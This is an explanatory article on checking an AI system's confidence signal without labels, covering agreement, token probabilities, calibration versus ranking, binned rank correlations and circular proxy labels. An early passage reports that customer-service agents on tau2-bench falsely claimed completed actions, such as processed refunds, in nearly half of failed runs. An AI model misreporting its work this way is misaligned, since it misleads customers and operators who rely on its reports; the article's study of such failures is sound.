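# Checking a Model's Confidence Signal Without Ground-Truth Labels: Rank Correlation With Task Success and Its Pitfalls

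## What is a confidence signal, and what does it mean to check one without labels?

A confidence signal is a number that an AI system gives for a task or an answer, meant to be higher when success is more likely. The system may state the number when asked how sure it is, or its operator may compute it, for example by running the same question ten times and counting how often the answers match. Many papers instead report uncertainty, which is the same signal reversed. A confidence signal is useful only if the low values fall on the tasks the system fails. Checking this normally requires labels, which are trusted records of whether each task succeeded, but these are often missing in everyday use.

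Suppose an airline uses an agent (a language model that can act through software tools) for customer service. Over a month, the agent handles several thousand requests to change flights and refund tickets. The log records every message and tool call, but not whether the customer got what they asked for. The airline wants to retry the doubtful cases or hand them to a person, and has enough staff to review perhaps one case in twenty.

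The agent's closing messages are a poor guide to which runs failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent's last message claimed a completed action, such as a processed refund, that had not happened. Advani could count these cases because the benchmark includes this checking program. The airline has no such program, and it would have little need for a confidence signal if it had a complete one.

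### The kinds of signal

The easiest confidence signal to obtain is stated confidence, the probability a model gives when asked. This takes only a prompt, so it works on any model behind a commercial interface. The exact request varies. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on command-line tasks, gave each model only the task instruction, asked five times for its probability of success, and took the mean. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 beside every action, and the target for that number is the probability that the whole episode ends in success, given everything that has happened so far. This number can reflect mistakes made during the episode, while a forecast made before the start cannot.

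A model's stated confidence also depends heavily on how the prompt asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. They had required in advance that the formats correlate at 0.60 or better, but the rank correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the number format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, and in about a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass when a wrong answer carried a penalty. Larger and newer models may be more consistent, but "the model's stated confidence" refers to a specific signal only once the prompt is fixed.

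Token probabilities come from the writing process itself. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but that product shrinks as answers get longer, so a common version takes the geometric mean. For $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$ the score is

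$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \ell_i\right).$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 have a product of 0.216, and the score is its cube root, 0.6. The signal takes no extra computation to produce, but the model's provider has to expose the probabilities. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most frontier models do not expose them consistently. The score also measures how probable the wording is, while the operator wants to know whether the answer is correct. A token can be improbable because the model could have phrased the same correct fact in five other ways.

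Agreement avoids that problem by comparing whole answers. The operator samples $n$ answers to one question, finds the most common one, and divides its count by $n$. (Papers such as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) call the result self-consistency.) Suppose the question is in which year the Suez Canal opened, and ten samples come back as follows:

- "1869", three times
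- "in 1869", twice
- "The canal opened in 1869", once
- "1859", three times
- "1871", once

Six of the ten give the year 1869, so agreement is 6/10 = 0.6. Comparing the raw strings would instead give 3/10, with "1869" and "1859" tied, so the signal depends on how answers are grouped. The calculation never uses the correct answer, so agreement would still be 0.6 if six samples had given 1859, the year digging began.

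Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the same groups but measures the spread over all of them instead of the size of the largest. If a share $p_k$ of the answers has meaning $k$, a simple estimate is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, and a higher value means lower confidence. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90. If the four answers outside the largest group had each named a different year, agreement would have stayed at 0.6 but entropy would have risen to 1.23. The method needs repeated samples and a way to decide which answers mean the same thing, usually a second language model, which can also make mistakes.

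Both of these signals raise costs by requiring more model calls. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that drawing $N$ samples at each of an agent's $T$ steps takes on the order of $N \times T$ calls, and concludes that prompting for stated confidence is the only practical choice for agents built on commercial interfaces. This conclusion seems a little strong for agreement, where the obstacles are cost and delay rather than access. An operator with short tasks or expensive failures might well pay for the extra calls.

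The remaining kind of confidence signal is a trained predictor, a small model fitted to past runs with known outcomes to estimate the probability of success from features of a run. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, averaged a coding agent's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) over the moments at which it chose an action, and fitted a logistic regression to them. Across three models and three coding environments, the predictor's AUROC, the probability that a random success gets higher confidence than a random failure, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 (0.5 is chance). Such a predictor needs labels for training and usually access to the model's internals. It also may not work for another agent. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) trained a separate predictor for each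 of its database agents, and a new agent would require a new set of runs.

An operator cannot assume that any one of these signals is reliable. When Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on tau2-bench, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 for GPT-4.1. For Kimi-K2.5 on the retail tasks, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, which is close to chance.

### Ranking and calibration

"Good" can mean two different things for a confidence signal. Ranking is the property that successes tend to get higher confidence than failures, whatever the numbers are. Calibration is the property that tasks given confidence 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time. A signal can have either one without the other. Here are two signals on the same ten tasks, of which five succeeded:

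| | Confidence on the 5 successes | Confidence on the 5 failures | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0.50 each | 0.50 each | none | exact |
| Signal B | 0.99 each | 0.95 each | perfect | very poor |

Signal A's average confidence matches the average success rate, but the signal is useless for choosing which tasks to retry. Signal B is severely overconfident, since every task scored at 0.95 failed, yet a threshold of 0.97 separates the failures from the successes perfectly.

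A signal much like Signal A occurs in practice. One of the baselines that Mammen and colleagues tested was a token-probability score adjusted to match observed success rates. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on shell-command tasks, its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual success rate) was 0.006, which is close to perfect, but its AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than chance. The agent succeeded on 22.5% of these tasks, so a score that stays near 0.225 on every run would look well calibrated without distinguishing successes from failures.

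Ghosh and colleagues saw a milder version on 842 questions for which they had several signals. Stated confidence, after adjustment, had about half the calibration error of agreement (0.037 against 0.070). But agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far the success rates of high-confidence and low-confidence groups differ from the overall rate. Agreement also had the better Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, which reflects both calibration and resolution.

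Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With labels, one can fit a curve that replaces each raw score with the success rate observed near that score. If the curve never slopes downward, it never reverses the order of two tasks. The clinical database study used this method and cut the calibration error from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07 on new data. Such a curve can't fix a signal that puts successes and failures in random order. The airline needs only ranking to choose the most doubtful 5% of cases for review, but it needs calibration to estimate how many failures remain among the other 95%.

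### Difficulty for the model and difficulty for people

When checking a confidence signal, the relevant difficulty of a task is how often this particular system fails it. Human judgements of difficulty match that failure rate only loosely, so low confidence on tasks that look hard to people is weak evidence that the signal works.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores based on the results of secondary-school students. They measured difficulty for the model separately, as its success rate over repeated attempts, and trained predictors of the model's success. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the rank correlation between these predictions and the student-based scores fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning effort to about 0.45 at the highest. Even for a single model,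 the match with human difficulty therefore depends on reasoning effort, which the operator can change.

The gap between human difficulty and model difficulty is clearer in newer models. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave 200 Dutch word puzzles to people and models, with three human answers per puzzle. All three people missed 43 of the puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those and 95.3% of the puzzles that all three people got right, so the two kinds of difficulty are still related. But an operator who treated human difficulty as the truth would mark a signal down for being confident on those 43 puzzles, where confidence was mostly justified.

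An agent's success rates across tasks can also be far more lopsided than human difficulty ratings would suggest. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), researchers ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 of them and never on 28. Measuring this takes repeated runs and a label for each run, which the airline lacks.

### History: selective prediction

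The question predates language models. In 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input, and worked out the best tradeoff between errors and refusals. El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the idea its modern form in 2010 and called it selective classification. The broader term is selective prediction, which means answering only when confident. It is measured by coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate on that share. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives a typical example, in which an image classifier's error rate on 10,000 labelled images fell from about 0.29 to about 0.06 after it rejected the half with the lowest confidence. Later work, such as Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), applied the approach to question answering.

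### What is missing when the labels are missing

The standard procedure, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, pairs each answer's uncertainty with a correctness value and computes some measure of how closely the two are related. The airline has uncertainty values but no correctness values, so it can't compute a correlation between them.

Logging more tasks without recording whether they succeeded cannot show whether confidence correlates with success. Suppose the log shows 500 tasks with confidence 0.9 and 500 with confidence 0.6. The log would look the same whether 95% of the first group and 60% of the second succeeded, or the reverse, but the correlation would be positive in the first case and negative in the second. Any "label-free" validation must therefore use something from outside the log. It can use a proxy label, such as a majority vote,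 a model judge's verdict or a text-overlap score. Or it can assume something about how the signals behave, for instance that two of them are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether a task succeeded, knowing one signal doesn't help predict the other. How reliable the result is depends on that proxy or assumption, and the operator's position determines which ones are available.

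In the worst case, the evaluator never learns whether the task succeeded. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for advice, close the window, and then either follow the advice or ignore it. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in its June Economic Index report that it had lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions. It has since started surveying users about their work and expectations, but the survey does not label individual tasks as successes or failures.

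Sometimes the outcome of a task becomes known only later. For example, a customer whose refund was never issued may complain after the next bank statement. Delayed outcomes are real labels, and an operator who can wait may use them to check last month's signal. However, the agent may have changed since then, and a lack of complaints does not establish success, because some customers never notice the failure and others give up.

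Many operators have only proxy labels. Anthropic's January Economic Index report (2026) gave success rates of 67% for conversations in its chat product and 49% for requests through its programming interface, based on Claude's own assessments of the transcripts. For the chat data, Anthropic compared its classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, and it describes the measures as directionally accurate rather than exact. That may well be enough for comparing broad categories of use. But to check a confidence signal, a proxy has to be right about individual tasks, and a judge is likely to miss the failures that matter most to the airline. Advani tested how well five judge models with five prompts could tell false claims of success on tau2-bench from real successes. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judge also received the full task specification.

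Checking a confidence signal is easiest when a small sample has true labels. A person can label a few hundred cases by looking up what happened in the database. Even a modest sample can test both the signal and a proxy for the labels. Advani read 200 failed runs by hand to check an automatic rule that separated false claims of success from honest admissions of failure, and agreed with the rule on 91.5% of them. Ghosh and colleagues audited 200 automatically graded answers and found five errors. In all five, the grader had rejected a correct mathematics answer because of its formatting, which made the models look slightly worse than they were.

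## How is the rank correlation computed, and what does binning do to it?

Suppose the airline has somehow learned the outcome of every task in its log. The usual recipe for testing its confidence signal then has four steps:

1. Sort the tasks by confidence.
2. Cut the sorted list into $B$ groups of equal size, called bins.
3. Compute the success rate of each group.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the order of the groups and their success rates.

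The resulting binned rank correlation is 1 if the success rate rises from each confidence bin to the next higher one, and −1 if it falls each time.

*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorted a small Qwen2.5 model's answers into five bins by confidence. From the lowest bin to the highest, 20%, 40%, 52%, 83% and 93% of the answers were correct. The paper stops at step 3, but step 4 would give a rank correlation of exactly 1.0. This confidence signal is probably good, but step 4 would also give 1.0 for success rates of 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%, and a signal with those rates would be nearly useless to the airline.

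### Spearman, Kendall and AUROC without bins

All three of the standard measures work directly on individual tasks, so binning is optional.

Spearman's coefficient replaces every value by its rank and then takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. When no two values are equal, this reduces to a formula that *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) uses to compare token probabilities with stated confidence:

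$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items.

Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of tasks. A pair is concordant if the task with higher confidence also has the better outcome, and discordant if it has the worse outcome. The coefficient is the share of pairs that are concordant minus the share that are discordant.

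AUROC uses only the pairs that contain one success and one failure, and counts a pair with equal confidence as half correct. Gneiting and Walz (2019) point out in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* that AUROC depends only on ranks, so stretching or squeezing the confidence scale doesn't change it as long as the order stays the same.

Take five tasks:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
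|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | success | success | failure | success | failure |

There are 3 × 2 = 6 success–failure pairs, and the signal orders five of them correctly (the exception is the failure at 0.80 and the success at 0.70). AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Kendall's coefficient divides by all ten pairs, including the four in which both tasks had the same outcome, so it is (5 − 1)/10 = 0.40. Spearman's coefficient is 0.58, calculated by the usual method of giving tied values their mid-rank, the average of the positions they occupy, and correlating the ranks. The formula with $d_i^2$ would give 0.63 because it assumes that there are no ties, whereas nearly every value in a list of successes and failures is tied.

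So the same five tasks yield 0.83, 0.58 or 0.40, while a perfect ranking would yield 1, 0.87 or 0.60, respectively. When a variable takes only a few values, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients can stay well below 1 even under perfect dependence. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) describes this as a failure of attainability.

For a success-or-failure outcome, we can calculate this shortfall exactly. Let $p$ be the overall success rate and $A$ the AUROC. Assume there are many tasks and no two have the same confidence, and let $u$ be each task's confidence percentile, from 0 to 1.

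If we compare a random success with a random task, the second task is also a success with probability $p$, and the first then has higher confidence half the time. With probability $1-p$ the second task is a failure, and the success has higher confidence with probability $A$. The average percentile of a success is therefore $p/2 + (1-p)A$. By the same reasoning, the average percentile of a failure is $p(1-A) + (1-p)/2$. Subtracting the failure average from the success average gives $A - \tfrac12$.

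The covariance between $u$ and a 0/1 outcome is $p(1-p)$ times that difference. The standard deviation of $u$ is $1/\sqrt{12}$, and that of the outcome is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the covariance by both gives

$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,(2A-1).$$

(For $n$ tasks there is an extra factor of $n/\sqrt{n^2-1}$, which matters for five tasks but not for five hundred.)

A perfect signal has $A = 1$, so the square root is the maximum value of Spearman's coefficient. This maximum is 0.87 when half the tasks succeed, 0.52 when 90% succeed and 0.38 when 95% succeed. An unbinned coefficient of 0.35 therefore means an AUROC of about 0.70 for an agent that succeeds half the time, but about 0.96 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. This makes it a mistake to compare raw Spearman coefficients between a weak agent and a strong one. AUROC avoids this problem. Kendall's coefficient equals $2p(1-p)(2A-1)$ and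 has the same problem in a worse form, with a maximum of 0.50 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.18 at $p = 0.9$.

Anyone converting published figures should check how the software ranked ties. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) also derives a linear relation between Spearman's coefficient and AUROC, but the relation is different because the paper does not use mid-ranks for the outcome. Under its definition, a signal unrelated to success has a coefficient of $6p^2 - 6p + 3$, which is 1.5 at $p = 0.5$. This is harmless within the paper's formulas, but the value should not be read as a correlation.

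### Binning measures direction, not strength

Suppose ten equal groups, in order of increasing confidence, have success rates that rise from 0.46 to 0.55 in steps of 0.01. The binned correlation is 1.0. If confidence is unrelated to success within each group, the AUROC is 0.53 and the unbinned Spearman coefficient is 0.06.

A signal like this would be nearly useless to the airline. If the airline reviewed the 100 tasks with the lowest confidence out of 1,000, it would find about 54 failures, compared with 49 or 50 in a random 100.

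The binned figure is so much higher because averaging removes the noise in individual outcomes. A single task either succeeds or fails, which obscures small differences in the chance of success. A large group's success rate has hardly any noise, so even a tiny difference between groups is enough to rank them correctly. With enough tasks, the binned coefficient reaches 1.0 for any steadily rising trend, however weak. The table shows the average binned coefficient expected for a signal whose success rate rises evenly from 0.455 at the lowest confidence to 0.555 at the highest. The values are based on a normal approximation to the noise in each group's success rate.

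| Tasks | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins | No bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Every cell uses the same signal, and only the amount of data and the number of bins change. Together, these can move the coefficient almost anywhere from 0.3 to 1, so a binned correlation of 0.9 can't be compared with another one unless both come from similar numbers of tasks and bins.

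Sociologists ran into this problem long before anyone binned model outputs. In 1950, Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to correlate the percentage of people who were Black with the percentage who were illiterate. Across the nine census divisions the correlation was 0.946. Across the 48 states it was 0.773. Across individuals it was 0.203. (These are Pearson correlations, but the mechanism is the same.)

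Robinson also gave an equation for the gap. Write $r$ for the correlation across individuals, $r_w$ for the average correlation inside the groups, and $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ for the shares of each variable's variance that lie between groups. The correlation across groups is then

$$r_e = \frac{r - r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}.$$

In the ten-group example, $X$ is the confidence percentile. The groups are slices of the confidence scale, so $\eta_X$ is 0.995. The outcome is almost pure noise for single tasks, so $\eta_Y$ is only 0.057. Because the correlation inside the groups is zero, the binned correlation is the individual correlation, 0.057, divided by $\eta_X \eta_Y$, which is also about 0.057, giving a ratio of 1.

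Robinson also found a case in which the sign changed. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118 across individuals but −0.619 across the nine divisions. Binning by confidence is less risky than grouping by region, but the sign can still flip, because Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the success rates and not the distances between them. Suppose the success rates of the nine least confident groups rise from 0.80 to 0.88 in steps of 0.01, while the most confident group, which an operator would be most inclined to leave unchecked, has a success rate of only 0.40. The binned correlation is +0.45, but the AUROC is about 0.42, which means that successes tend to get lower confidence than failures.

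Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot stand in for individual ones. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019), the machine-learning researchers Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim cite Robinson as their reason for analysing individual judgements instead of group averages. They prefer Kendall's coefficient because its confidence intervals are more reliable.

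### How often luck produces a high coefficient

A binned correlation also rests on very few data points. Step 4 uses only $B$ points, one per group, however many tasks the airline has. If confidence is unrelated to success and no two groups tie, every order of the success rates is equally likely. Four groups have 24 possible orders, so a perfect correlation of 1.0 occurs by chance 1 time in 24. With five groups, it occurs 1 time in 120.

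A coefficient slightly below 1 is much easier to get by chance than a perfect one. With five groups, swapping two neighbours gives $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and a coefficient of 0.9. There are four such swaps, plus the perfect ordering, so 0.9 or better has probability 5/120, or about 4%. With four groups, one such swap gives 0.8, and 0.8 or better has probability 4/24, or one in six.

A perfect score by chance becomes more likely when someone tests many signals and reports the best. If ten worthless signals each get an independent four-bin test, the chance that at least one scores 1.0 is about 35%.

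With more bins, a high coefficient is less likely to arise by chance. The standard deviation of the coefficient under pure chance is $1/\sqrt{B-1}$, which is 0.5 for five bins and 0.33 for ten. But as the table above shows, more bins also lower the expected coefficient for a weak but real trend, so a low coefficient with twenty bins and 500 tasks is only weak evidence against a trend. Unbinned measures avoid this trade-off because they use every task individually.

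### Ties, ceilings and bin edges

The method requires sorting tasks by confidence, but many signals give a lot of tasks the same or similar values. Agreement over ten samples can take only ten values. Stated confidence often clusters near the top of the scale. For example, the small Qwen models gave 90 or higher in most of their replies.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 tasks have a confidence of exactly 1.0, and the evaluator divides the list into five groups of 200. The top three groups then contain only tasks with the same score, and something irrelevant, such as position in the file, determines which task lands in which group. If the two lower groups have the lowest success rates and are in the right order, the coefficient will be 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 or 0.6, depending only on how the top 600 tasks were split. Keeping tied tasks together avoids this problem but leaves only three groups, which would fall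 into perfect order by chance one time in six.

Ties also weaken the unbinned coefficient by leaving less ranking to measure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) computed the unbinned Spearman correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was correct, for twelve combinations of model and benchmark. All twelve were positive, but none exceeded 0.6. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 had the lowest coefficient, 0.20, and also the highest average agreement, 0.89. With so many answers near full agreement, differences in agreement can do little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This may be only part of the explanation, since the success rate also affects the coefficient.

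A simple check is to report what share of tasks has the most common score. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) does something similar. It warns that Spearman's coefficient can mislead when one variable is heavily concentrated at a single value, then shows that no single value in its data accounts for more than 40% of the total.

The position of the bin edges also matters. Equal-sized bins contain the same number of tasks, while equal-width bins span equal ranges of confidence and may contain very different numbers of tasks. In the five-bin example at the start, the paper calls its bins quantile-based, which should mean they hold equal numbers of answers, but every bin is exactly 2.78 points wide. If the bins did hold equal numbers, the AUROC would be about 0.81. Otherwise, it can't be calculated from the success rates alone, and the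 20% success rate in the bottom bin might come from a handful of answers.

Evaluators should fix the number of bins and their edges before looking at the outcomes. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026), a mathematical paper on map data, proves that, under mild conditions, someone who can draw three or more groups freely after seeing the data can produce any correlation from −1 to 1. With two groups, the result can only be +1 or −1. In a simulated map where the true correlation was 0.35, merging 400 small areas into 20 connected zones gave correlations anywhere from −0.95 to 1.00. An evaluator who cuts a sorted list into bins has far less freedom, but trying four, five, eight and ten bins and keeping the best result is a milder form of the same problem.

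### Rank-calibration error

Huang and colleagues, in the 2024 paper on uncertainty in language models, proposed a different summary of the ranking, called rank-calibration error (RCE). Their motivation was that free-form answers often get a graded score, such as the amount of text they share with a reference answer, instead of a verdict of right or wrong. AUROC needs a cut-off to turn that score into successes and failures. For GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the choice of cut-off changed which signal looked best: the answer's total token probability looked worse than the alternatives at cut-offs below 0.2 and best above 0.8. (Whether text overlap is an acceptable proxy label in the first place is a separate problem.)

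RCE avoids the cut-off. Let $\mathrm{reg}(c)$ be the average correctness of all answers with confidence $c$. For a given answer with confidence $C$, take two numbers: the share of answers whose confidence is at least as high, and the share of answers whose expected correctness is at least as high. If the signal ranks answers properly, the two shares are equal. An answer in the top 10% by confidence is then also in the top 10% by expected correctness. RCE is the average gap:

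$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_C\Big|\,\mathbb{P}_{C'}\big(\mathrm{reg}(C') \ge \mathrm{reg}(C)\big) - \mathbb{P}_{C'}\big(C' \ge C\big)\Big|,$$

where $C'$ is the confidence of another random answer. Zero is the best possible value.

The exact $\mathrm{reg}$ is unknown, so the estimator uses bins again. It divides the answers into $B$ groups of equal size and computes each group's average confidence and average correctness. For each group, it then finds the share of other groups whose average confidence is at least as high, and the share whose average correctness is at least as high. The estimate is the absolute difference between these two shares, averaged across all groups.

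For example, five groups in order of rising confidence might have success rates of 0.60, 0.70, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90. Three of the other four groups have higher confidence than the second group, but only two have a higher success rate, so the difference is 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25. For the third group, two have higher confidence and three have a higher success rate, so the difference is also 0.25 in absolute value. The difference is zero for the remaining groups, so the average over all five gives an estimate of 0.5/5 = 0.10. The binned Spearman coefficient for the same groups is 0.9.

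The RCE estimator and Spearman's formula both use differences in rank, but the estimator averages absolute differences while Spearman's formula adds up squared ones. RCE therefore has the same weakness as the binned correlation, and the ten groups running from 0.46 to 0.55 get a perfect score of 0. The exact definition, which involves no binning, also gives 0 for any strictly rising trend, however shallow.

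Theorem 1 of the paper relates RCE to calibration for right-or-wrong outcomes. If a signal has an RCE of zero, exactly one strictly monotone rescaling turns it into a calibrated probability. Conversely, any strictly monotone rescaling of a calibrated confidence has an RCE of zero. This is useful because a signal with the right order needs only a new scale. But for the ten-group signal, the new scale would run from 0.46 to 0.55, so the airline would have calibrated probabilities that hardly distinguish one task from another.

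RCE and calibration error can vary independently when both are above 0 and at most 1/2. Huang and colleagues prove that for any pair of values in that range, some confidence signal has the first as its RCE and the second as its calibration error.

A continuous signal that carries no information has an RCE of 1/2. Expected correctness is the same at every confidence level, so the first share is always 1, while the second is spread evenly between 0 and 1. RCE behaves oddly in two cases. A signal that ranks every answer exactly backwards also has an RCE of 1/2, although flipping it would make it excellent. A signal that gives every answer the same confidence has an RCE of 0, because both shares are 1 for every answer.

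On noise, the groups fall in a random order, and the estimator averages $(B+1)/(3B)$ rather than 1/2. That is 0.40 for five bins, 0.37 for ten and 0.35 for twenty, and collecting more answers does not change it. For Llama-2-chat on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, several signals had an RCE of about 0.30. This is hard to distinguish from noise, which with twenty bins averages 0.35 and varies by about 0.05 from sample to sample. Readers who assume the scale ends at 0.5 could mistake such a score for a mediocre signal. With the same model on TriviaQA, total token probability scored between 0.01 and 0.05, so the estimator can separate good ordering from bad.

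Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done a thorough statistical analysis of the estimator. They repeated each measurement on 20 resampled versions of the data and tested different sample sizes, which shows roughly how much the estimates vary but not how biased they are. They also argue that AUROC and similar measures depend too much on how good the model is. This criticism is fair for their worked example, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. It seems weaker for AUROC, because a perfect signal scores 1 and a worthless one scores 0.5 whatever the model's success rate.

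Later work has made more progress on calibration error, which has long had the same problem with bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that the binned estimate is biased, is sensitive to the number of bins, and can be zero for a miscalibrated model. Their alternative measure sorts the tasks by confidence, takes each task's outcome minus its confidence, multiplies that by the same quantity for the next task in the list, and averages the products. Neighbouring tasks have nearly the same confidence, so chance differences average out and shared overconfidence or underconfidence remains. The measure needs no bins, and they prove that on average it never overstates the true squared calibration error. They call it rankECE, but it measures calibration, not ranking. There still seems to be no comparable analysis of the RCE estimator.

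### What to report with a binned correlation

Computing the binned coefficient requires the success rate of each group, so these rates are easy to report alongside it, and they are more informative. A plot or table of the rates, with the number of tasks and a confidence interval for each group, shows whether success climbs from 20% to 93% or from 46% to 55%, and whether the most confident group departs from the trend.

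An unbinned statistic with an interval should appear next to the curve. Pohle and colleagues supply intervals for all the common rank correlations, including for data with ties, and say these were previously unavailable for most of them. Under independence, the tie-adjusted Spearman coefficient has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is also a good approximation for weak correlations. For the weak signal in the table, 5,000 tasks would typically give a coefficient of 0.06 with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09, or an AUROC of 0.53 with an interval of about 0.52 to 0.55. The relationship is therefore real but very small, and the binned correlation of 0.80 for the same data does not show how small it is. Each of the ten groups would also have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on its success rate, four times the true difference between neighbouring groups.

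Gneiting and Walz's coefficient of predictive ability generalises AUROC to outcomes that are graded instead of right or wrong. It is a weighted average of the AUROC over all possible cut-offs between grades, so nobody has to pick one.

The risk–coverage curve shows the ranking in a form closer to the airline's decision. It plots the error rate among accepted tasks against the share of tasks accepted, starting from the most confident. For the five tasks above, the error rate is 0 after the first and second tasks, then 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The area under the curve is the average of these five numbers, 0.20. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that this area is a weighted average of the errors, in which a task at confidence percentile $u$ has weight $-\ln(1-u)$. An error at the 99th percentile therefore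 counts between six and seven times as much as one at the median. The area also depends on the overall error rate, so it cannot replace AUROC for comparing different agents, and the usual estimate is somewhat biased in small samples. But it penalises the ten-group signal whose most confident group failed 60% of the time, even though that signal had a binned correlation of +0.45.

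## When does the validation become circular?

Spearman's coefficient, AUROC and the risk–coverage curve all need an outcome for every task. An evaluator without outcomes can substitute a proxy label, but the result then measures how well the signal predicts the proxy. If the signal and the proxy draw on the same information, or in the extreme case are the same measurement, they can match closely no matter how often the system fails.

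### Agreement checked against itself

Suppose a system samples ten answers to each question and returns the most common one, with agreement as its confidence. The evaluator has no answer key, so they draw an eleventh sample and count the task as a success if it matches the returned answer. Here are made-up results for five groups of equal size:

| Agreement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
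| Eleventh sample matches | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Returned answer is correct | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A fresh sample matches the most common answer with a probability about equal to the agreement. The match rate would be slightly lower in practice, because the most common answer among ten samples usually leads partly by chance. Given enough questions, the match rate still rises from each agreement group to the next for any model, so the binned rank correlation is 1.0 by construction, even if every answer is wrong.

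The same signal has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true outcomes. Its AUROC is 0.60 against the true outcomes and 0.83 against the proxy. The gap is widest in the top group, where the proxy shows no failures but half the answers are wrong.

Drawing more samples would make the match rates more precise but would not show which answers are true. Using the majority vote as the label for another signal from the same model is a milder version of the same mistake. If the model has learned a wrong date, that date may appear in most samples and also receive high confidence.

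### How proxy errors change AUROC

A proxy can make many mistakes and still be usable, as long as the mistakes don't depend on the signal. Let $A$ be the true AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of proxy successes that really failed, and $b$ the share of proxy failures that really succeeded. Assume that the proxy and the signal are conditionally independent given the true outcome. Now pick a random proxy success and a random proxy failure. There are four possibilities:

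- The proxy is right about both, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The signal orders them correctly with probability $A$.
- Both tasks really succeeded, with probability $(1-a)b$. The signal puts either one higher with probability ½.
- Both tasks really failed, with probability $a(1-b)$. The chance is again ½.
- The proxy is wrong about both, with probability $ab$. The signal matches the proxy's order with probability $1-A$.

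Adding these up and subtracting ½ gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (1-a-b)\,\big(A - \tfrac12\big).$$

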